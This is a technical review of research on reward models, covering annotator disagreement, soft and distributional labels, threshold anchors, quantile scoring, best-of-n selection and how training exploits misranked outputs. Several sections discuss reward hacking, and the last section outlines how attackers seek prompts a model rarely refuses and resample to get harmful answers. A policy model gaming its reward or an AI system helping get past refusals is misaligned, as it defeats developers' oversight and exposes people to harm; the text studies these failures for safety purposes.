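*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* finds that a Bradley-Terry model learns smaller score gaps when trained on soft labels, which record how the votes divided, than when trained on majority labels. Soft labels make the model's probabilities more realistic but don't consistently improve its accuracy. For models with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, soft labels gave 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench and majority labels gave 75.9%. With 8 billion parameters, soft labels gave 72.6% and majority labels gave 69.0%.

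The drawbacks are easier to see in a different task, sexism detection, which Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) studied in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether comments were sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them. The researchers trained two language models in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator. They compared the predicted share of "sexist" votes with the actual share.

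Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but made predictions worse on unanimous comments in six of the eight. We would expect this pattern if the models simply became more cautious, because lowering a prediction from 95% to 80% brings it closer to a two-to-one vote but further from a unanimous one.

The overall improvement was small. When each model was trained and tested within one dialect, the average error in the predicted share was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate outputs for each annotator. None of the methods reliably identified the contested comments. The best AUROC was 0.672, compared with about 0.6 for a simple model based on word frequencies.

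These comments have only three votes each, so their soft labels are very imprecise. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested whether training on the individual votes works better. They compared soft labels with drawing one vote at random for each image on each pass through the data, using 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled.

With five votes per image, random draws gave a prediction error of 0.560, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. Prediction error here is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to people's labels, so lower is better. With all the votes, the two methods were practically equal, at 0.505 and 0.510, while majority labels did much worse at 0.728. The advantage of random draws with five votes appeared consistently, but it rests on only five training runs, too few to pass a strict statistical test. It was largest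 for images where the five votes were least representative of the full set.

Recognising objects in photographs is very different from comparing chatbot answers. Still, most preference datasets have five votes or fewer per pair, so a developer who wants to preserve disagreement should probably try training on individual votes before trying soft labels.

### Predicting a spread of judgments

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning in 2024 to handle hidden context, their term for influences on votes that the data don't record, such as who is voting. One version gives each output an average and a variance and adjusts both to make the recorded winners as likely as possible under Thurstone's formula. It ignores ties and treats slight and strong preferences alike.

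Zhang and colleagues changed the method so that it learns from that extra information. They assume that an annotator calls a tie if their opinions of two outputs differ by less than 0.5, has a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and has a strong preference beyond that. Suppose two outputs are equally good on average. Votes will then divide evenly whatever the dispersion, but the strength of those votes will vary:

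| Standard deviation of the difference in opinions | Ties | Slight preferences | Strong preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

Their model also treats a person's judgments of two outputs as more closely linked when more annotators call the pair a tie.

For HelpSteer2, they trained another model to predict what share of annotators would give an output each rating from 1 to 5. It treats an output as divisive if it is likely to receive both 1s and 5s. The results were:

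| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Distributional preference learning | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Average and variance, with strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
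| Shares of ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best distributional model improved detection by about 0.16 over the best Bradley-Terry model. On MultiPref, this came with no loss of accuracy, but on HelpSteer2 the best detector was slightly less accurate at picking the preferred response.

An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. Annotators had strong opposing preferences on 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Assuming the model's ratings follow bell curves, a rough calculation suggests that if a developer flagged the 15% of pairs the model rated most divisive, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would be divisive. That is better than the 15% from random flagging, but not good enough to replace a second or third annotator.

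The researchers applied the detector to WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, and read the 50 prompts whose responses it predicted would be most divisive. In 21 of them, some language models had complied with the request while others refused, and in eight the request was unclear. The researchers didn't read a comparison sample of less divisive prompts, so we don't know how unusual those numbers are.

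The same detector is badly suited to studying the worst outputs. If half the annotators give an answer a 1 and the other half a 3, they disagree about whether it is terrible or mediocre. But nobody gives it a 5, so the detector would rate it as not divisive at all. The variance of the predicted ratings would measure this disagreement better.

### Two camps or one broad spread?

A bell curve has a single peak, so it describes two opposing camps poorly. If half of the annotators give an answer a 1 and half give it a 5, a model that predicts only an average and a variance will treat 3 as the most likely rating, although nobody chose it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict several peaks. It did so more often for examples with stronger disagreement, on both HelpSteer2's individual ratings and MultiPref's votes. This is encouraging, because a developer might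 want to treat an answer that half of people find harmful differently from one that everybody finds slightly flawed.

Predicting the amount of disagreement precisely is harder. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tested models on datasets that included offensive language and hate speech. Items with more disagreement generally got higher predicted variances, but the predictions bunched in the middle. Models had trouble telling moderate from strong disagreement, and rarely predicted a variance of exactly zero even when people agreed. Models trained to predict the whole distribution of ratings often ranked items by disagreement better than models trained to predict the variance directly, probably because a variance calculated from a few ratings is a noisy target.

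If reward models have the same tendency, their predictions would understate any real difference in disagreement between good and bad outputs. A researcher using them to test for such a difference might wrongly conclude that it was small.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues represent disagreement with a set of reward models instead of a single spread. They call the set calibrated if, for each pair, the share of models that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. If annotators prefer A by three votes to two, for example, three of five models might score A higher. Unlike a single average and variance for each output, the set can represent consistent tastes, since the same two models might score the shorter answer higher in every pair. But if annotators split because they were choosing at random, the set would represent differences in taste that don't exist.

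### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that Thurstone's model, like the models described at the start of this report, predicts the same votes if you add the same number to every average or multiply every average and dispersion by the same positive number. A model could therefore assign an output a dispersion of 0.5 or 5 and fit the votes equally well.

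The problem is worse in practice because people normally compare outputs only with other outputs for the same prompt, so the number added to the scores or the multiplier can differ from one prompt to the next. The votes therefore can't show that all the answers to one prompt are bad and all the answers to another are good, or that people disagree more about one prompt's answers than the other's. If annotators mean the same thing by "significantly better" on every prompt, the cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues use for ties and strong preferences help with the multiplier, but not with the absolute level.

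The proposed solution is to ask, for each output, whether it is above a low threshold of quality and whether it is above a high one. If we know what share of people would put an output above each threshold, we can calculate its average and dispersion. With thresholds of 2 and 4, for example:

| People who rate it above 2 | People who rate it above 4 | Average | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 3 | 1 |
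| 69% | 31% | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |

To get these figures, we convert each share into its position on a standard bell curve, so 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The dispersion is the distance between the thresholds divided by the distance between the positions, here 2 / 2 = 1. The average is the low threshold plus the dispersion times the first position, here 2 + 1 × 1 = 3.

The method works less well for the worst outputs. If two outputs both average 0 but have dispersions of 0.5 and 0.8, only about 0.003% of people would rate the first above 2, and 0.6% the second. Even a panel of fifty would usually reject both unanimously. The paper notes that thresholds carry little information when nearly everyone gives the same answer. To learn how much people disagree about terrible outputs, a developer would need a lower threshold, such as one that separates useless answers from harmful ones.

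### Do the thresholds measure human disagreement?

Most preference datasets lack such threshold judgments, so the researchers derived them from other AI models' scores. Either the Skywork reward model or one of two versions of DeepSeek V4, acting as a judge, scored every output. The thresholds were the scores that separated the bottom quarter and the top quarter of outputs from the rest.

The resulting reward models did better on RewardBench. These are the results for models with 3 billion parameters, along with the accuracy of the outside models themselves:

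| Source of the threshold labels | Source's own accuracy | Accuracy after training on MultiPref | Accuracy after training on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 93.1% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.1% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 80.4% | 83.8% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref with soft labels scored 71.7%, so the Skywork thresholds added more than ten points. But on PPE-P, a second preference benchmark, accuracy fell from 59.3% for the ordinary model to 56.3% with one set of thresholds. With HelpSteer3, however, the Skywork thresholds raised PPE-P accuracy from 60.9% to 63.0%, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref improved slightly, from 60.4% to 61.3%.

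The thresholds may have helped because they import another model's knowledge. All three sources were more accurate on RewardBench than the reward model trained on MultiPref without thresholds, so their labels could have improved results even if dispersion were irrelevant. Copying the sources doesn't explain everything, since Flash was the least accurate source but gave better results than Pro, and one reward model surpassed Flash. The paper doesn't report a fairer test, which would give the same good, middling and bad labels to an ordinary reward model with no dispersion.

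The estimated dispersion also probably doesn't measure disagreement between people. In the paper's simulation, each threshold label came from a random draw from the output's spread of opinions, and the method recovered both the averages and the dispersions. In the real experiments, each label came from a single score by one outside model, Skywork. If people are divided between giving an answer 1 and 5 but Skywork places it in the middle, its label is "middle", and training on that label favours a small dispersion. The reward model therefore learns from these labels how predictable Skywork's score is, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

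The votes contain human disagreement, but the researchers discarded evenly split pairs, which were presumably among the most disputed. In one of their four datasets, PersonalLLM, the annotators were ten reward models rather than people.

HelpSteer2 would allow a better test. Its individual ratings show how many people rated each output above a given threshold, so they could replace the labels from Skywork or DeepSeek. Researchers could also hold some ratings back and check whether they vary more for outputs with high predicted dispersion.

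### Are the low-scoring outputs the disputed ones?

The correlation between a reward model's estimates of average score and dispersion, whether positive or negative, is weak evidence about whether people disagree more over bad outputs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports that the two estimates are strongly correlated when the model learns from votes alone, and that adding thresholds weakens the correlation.

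The undetermined scale can by itself produce a correlation between score and dispersion. Suppose a model gives the outputs for one prompt average scores of 1 and 2 and dispersions of 0.5. The outputs for another prompt get the same votes, but the model happens to double everything, giving them averages of 2 and 4 and dispersions of 1. Higher scores now go with higher dispersion. If the model had started from averages of −4 and −3 instead, with the same votes, doubling would have given −8 and −6, and lower scores would go with higher dispersion.

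Thresholds rule out this kind of arbitrary stretching, but the dispersion then depends partly on the outside model's scores. If Skywork's scores are harder to predict for bad outputs, for instance because they go wrong in more varied ways, the reward model will estimate higher dispersions for those outputs even if people agree. The correlation between average and dispersion is useful evidence only if the thresholds come from people and the predicted dispersions match new human ratings.

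### Lasting disagreement or noise?

Even a perfect prediction of how votes will split doesn't show whether people hold firm opposing views or choose at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes without a tie option can't settle this, or show how many annotators had no preference. Here are three groups that would all vote 60% to 40% for output A:

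| Group | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier vote |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% choose at random | 48% | 40% |

A reward model trained on ordinary votes would learn the same thing from all three groups. The gap between the two columns, which measures how much of the disagreement is lasting, is 0 percentage points for the first group, 48 for the second and 8 for the third. Saravanan and colleagues show that having the same annotators vote again is enough to estimate the lasting disagreement, and that letting people abstain is enough to estimate how many have no preference. A developer who wants both estimates needs repeated votes and abstentions.

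We can apply this to the Arabic comments. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. Since 34% of comments were contested, two annotators disagreed about 23% of the time on average. Bazaid and Zubiaga also repeated 96 comments in later sessions, and annotators contradicted their earlier judgment only 6.6% of the time. Subtracting that leaves about 16 of the 23 percentage points, so about 70% of the disagreement seems to be lasting. The true figure may be lower if annotators remembered some of their answers. It could be much lower for chatbot answers, because people changed about a third of their choices in the small repeat test described earlier.

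Estimating lasting disagreement for each pair separately would be expensive. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeated votes and 64 votes with an option to abstain. No developer will collect that many votes on every pair. A more realistic plan is to collect repeated votes and abstentions on a small part of the data and estimate lasting disagreement for whole categories, such as refusals or pairs in which both answers contain errors.

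### Scoring by the harsher judgments

A developer who has an average and a dispersion for each output can use them to make the reward more cautious. Instead of the average, the reward can be a low quantile, such as the score that only the harshest 10% of people would go below. Under a bell curve, that is the average minus 1.28 times the dispersion:

| Output | Average | Dispersion | 10% quantile |
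|---|---|---|---|
| Good, little dispute | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Slightly better on average, but disputed | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Poor, little dispute | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Ordinary scoring would favour the disputed output, but quantile scoring puts it last. That is sensible if the harshest annotators have noticed something dangerous. But if they just dislike long answers, the reward model ranks a poor answer above one that most people like.

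*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* tested quantile scoring on 500 prompts, using 64 answers per prompt from a small language model. Reward models trained on MultiPref with thresholds chose the best answer from up to 64 candidates. When they used lower quantiles, the chosen answers scored higher on average under a separate, larger reward model. Because the larger model stood in for human judgment, the result shows that cautious scoring reduced some of the reward model's errors, but not that it better served people who would have objected to an answer.

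*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also lowers the reward for outputs with uncertain scores. It gives each output a distribution of rewards and measures uncertainty by how much those distributions overlap. A policy can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's faults, which is called reward hacking. The method delayed this by 50% compared with standard Bradley-Terry models.

Some measures of uncertainty reflect disagreement between reward models rather than between people. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that reward models trained separately on the same preference data can disagree substantially, and it penalises outputs on which they do. Those models might all give an average score to a joke that half of people love and half find offensive. They might also give very different scores to an unusual answer that everyone would reject. This penalty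 guards against errors in training, while scoring outputs by a low quantile of human judgments gives more influence to the people who object.

Neither penalty helps with faults that annotators consistently miss, like the wrong drug dose in the earlier example, because the model will predict little disagreement.

Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined involved style or unclear requests, so penalizing all disputed outputs would mostly push the policy towards cautious, conventional writing. A developer could avoid much of this by collecting separate ratings for safety and accuracy, and using a low quantile of the scores only for those two. Differences in taste would then affect the average score without adding a penalty.

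## Do mistakes about the worst outputs affect the trained model?

Mistakes about the worst outputs affect the trained model mainly when a bad output gets a higher score than a good one. Misranking two bad outputs usually matters much less, because training makes both rare. It can still matter a lot on prompts where the policy rarely gives a good answer, or when one output is far more harmful than the other.

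### Picking the best of 16

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model generates n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the top score.

Suppose 25% of the possible outputs for a prompt are bad. The chance that 16 samples are all bad is 0.25¹⁶, or about one in four billion. If the reward model scores every good output above every bad one, the order of the bad ones practically never matters. On a hard prompt where 90% of outputs are bad, all 16 samples are bad 18.5% of the time (0.9¹⁶). In those cases, the reward model's ranking of the bad outputs determines which one the user gets.

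Now suppose the reward model also overrates 1% of the bad outputs, scoring them above every good one. Whenever one of these appears among the samples, the user gets a bad output:

| Samples | All bad (25% bad outputs) | At least one overrated (25% bad outputs) | All bad (90% bad outputs) | At least one overrated (90% bad outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 65.6% | 3.6% |
| 16 | almost never | 3.9% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
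| 64 | almost never | 14.8% | 0.1% | 43.9% |

As the number of samples grows, the order of the bad outputs matters less and overrated outputs matter more. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the highest-scoring of 64 samples is in the top 1% of scores about half the time. A fault that affects only those scores can therefore ruin the selection while barely changing the reward model's average accuracy.

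### When bad outputs get noisier scores

If annotators disagree more about bad outputs, a reward model's scores for those outputs may also be less reliable. This could do more damage than the same amount of noise spread evenly across all outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors in all scores follow the same bell-shaped distribution, picking the highest-scoring output from a larger number of samples never gives a worse result on average. If the errors are largest for bad outputs, taking more samples can eventually give worse results than choosing at random.

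For example, suppose half of the outputs are good, and the reward model's scores for them average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its scores for the bad outputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The reward model ranks a good output above a bad one 74% of the time, but nearly all the very high scores belong to bad outputs, because a score of 3 is four standard deviations above average for a good output and only two for a bad one. The highest-scoring output is good 62% of the time with two samples, 35% with 16 and 7% with 64.

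Similarly, one of the reward models that Gui and colleagues simulated ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but the quality of the outputs it selected peaked at 32 samples and was clearly worse by 512.

Failures were rarer with real reward models. The researchers tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. With the worst of these models, choosing the top-scoring program out of 32 gave a correct one 17.1 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The incorrect programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and slightly more likely to include a description of what the code did.

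These six models also ranked programs poorly in general, with accuracies between 39% and 54%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have detected the problem. The experiment doesn't show that human disagreement caused the errors.

### How training exploits a high score

Training a policy can exploit overrated outputs much as best-of-n does, which leads to reward hacking. In theory, training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy ends with

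new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time, a useless one a quarter of the time and a dangerous one a quarter of the time. With β = 0.5, different scores lead to these results:

| Scores (good, useless, dangerous) | Good | Useless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 25% | 25% |
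| Correct order (2, 0, −1) | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Bad answers swapped (2, −1, 0) | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Dangerous answer overrated (2, 0, 3) | 21.3% | 0.2% | 78.5% |

Swapping the two bad answers doesn't change how likely the policy is to give the good one, but overrating the dangerous answer makes it the policy's usual reply. This general kind of reward hacking is a problem in practice. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, for instance, policies trained with two of the simpler reward models quickly got worse.

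In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain which errors matter by looking at individual training steps. The usual algorithms generally make an output more likely if it scores above the average of the policy's current outputs, and less likely if it scores below. If two bad outputs both score below the average, both become less likely even if the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. But if the average lies between their scores, the wrong order makes the worse output more likely. This can happen early in training or on hard prompts, when the average is still low.

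Their theory also predicts that scoring an output wrongly has little effect on training if the starting policy almost never produces it. Some errors can even help. A policy can get stuck producing mediocre answers that it is already likely to produce, and scoring those answers too low can push it towards better ones.

These proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models, using versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

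### Telling great answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy among the best outputs matters most. Its theory assumes that the quality of the starting policy's outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 1. It then reverses the reward model's ranking within the best or the worst part of that range. The paper's formula gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy would win against the starting one:

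| Reward model's ranking | Light training (β = 1) | Heavy training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.2% | 90.0% |
| Worst half reversed | 56.6% | 89.8% |
| Best half reversed | 55.6% | 59.5% |

With heavy training, reversing the order of the scores within the worst half of outputs does almost no harm, but reversing it within the best half does severe harm because an output of only average quality then gets the top score. With light training, the policy still produces many outputs from the worst half, so the two kinds of error do similar damage.

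However, the reversals stay within each half, so no output from the worst half ever outranks one from the best half. The calculation shows that misordering bad outputs usually matters less than misordering good ones, but errors on bad outputs aren't necessarily safe to ignore, because a reward model could also overrate some of them.

The paper's experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a different kind of reward. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and a smaller model checked each answer against it. The researchers improved the checklists by having GPT-4.1 look for differences between pairs of answers from either a good model or a great one. They then measured how well the checklists predicted GPT-4.1's own preferences, both between strong answers and between weak answers from the untrained policy:

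| Pairs used to improve the checklist | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers | Trained policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

The win rates are against a stronger model on general prompts. Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as mistakes.

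Replacing one good pair with one great pair made the checklist more accurate on strong answers and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and the trained policy improved, which supports the theory. The last two rows are evidence against it, because the diverse pairs slightly lowered accuracy on strong answers and raised it on weak ones, yet the policy still improved. These accuracy differences could be due to chance, since the test used only 1,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 also judged the final answers, so the win rates may partly reflect how well the policy learned to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4.1 rates highly.

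### Correct rankings with tiny gaps

Training can be slow even when a reward model ranks every output correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens when the outputs a policy is likely to produce all get similar scores, because the policy then gets only a weak signal about which outputs to make more likely.

To test this, they treated one strong reward model's scores as the truth and used several other reward models to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. One of these ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between scores, giving them a variance of 0.11. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but their scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. But with long enough training,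 true quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

After one pass through the training prompts, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement, while its accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28. The researchers had deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy slowly, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

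A reward model's average accuracy may not show how much its ranking of bad outputs matters in training. When the policy produces only bad answers to a prompt, it can improve on that prompt only if the reward model scores the less bad ones higher. If annotators split over those answers and the reward model gives them nearly equal scores, the policy will learn little from the prompt. Some training algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt, which would reduce this problem but also magnify any noise in the ranking.

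### Does the rejected output matter?

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so the quality of both outputs could affect the result. To find out which matters more, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five outputs for each prompt and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then fixed one output in each pair and varied the other. These are the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, using about 42,000 prompts:

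| Quality of the output that varies | Preferred output varies, worst one rejected | Rejected output varies, best one preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Improving the preferred output from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 percentage points. Changing the rejected output changed it by at most 2.9 points. In a separate test with identical preferred outputs, widening the quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

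The first column also shows that pairs of poor outputs can be useful. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%, and training it to prefer the low-quality output over the worst one doubled that rate. On a smaller set of prompts, though, the same kind of pair raised the win rate only to 15.2% and lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 74.3% to 66.5%.

In every pair in this study, the output marked as preferred was the one the reward model rated higher. The results therefore show which outputs are most useful to learn from, but not how much damage a wrong label does. They also come from DPO and may not apply to reward models, which only assign scores.

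Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, come closer to testing wrong labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers over those of a weaker 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's average score across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they trained it with the labels reversed instead, its score fell to 63.2.

A simpler experiment had a much larger effect. The researchers defined better answers as those with more bold section headings. Their model normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, even though both kinds of answer had fewer than its usual number. Training on the reversed pairs cut the number to 1.1. The order of two "bad" outputs can therefore matter a great deal if the pairs consistently favor the same change.

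Reversing every label is much more extreme than making occasional mistakes. Random mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, but a bias shared by annotators would not. If annotators regularly preferred the more confident of two wrong answers, the policy could learn to sound confident everywhere, even where it would otherwise have given a good answer.

### Hard prompts, attackers and rare harms

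People who try to get around a model's safeguards look for prompts where bad outputs are common. For most harmful requests, the policy can easily produce a refusal, which is an acceptable output. But suppose an attacker finds a wording that the policy refuses only 2% of the time. If the reward model picks from sixteen samples, all sixteen will be harmful 72% of the time, and the attacker will then see the harmful answer that the reward model ranks highest.

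Attackers can also ask repeatedly. In the example with three answers, swapping the scores of the useless and dangerous ones raised the chance of the dangerous answer from 0.1% to 0.9%. Someone who asks 100 times would have a 60% chance of getting it at least once, compared with 12% with the correct order. Since a dangerous answer can do far more harm than a useless one, this mistake could matter more than many errors among good outputs.

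The training studies described here would probably miss a rise of 0.8 percentage points in dangerous answers, because it would hardly affect the average quality, win rates or benchmark scores they measured. They therefore provide fairly good evidence that the top of the ranking matters most for a policy's typical answers, but weak evidence that it does for the rarest and most harmful ones.
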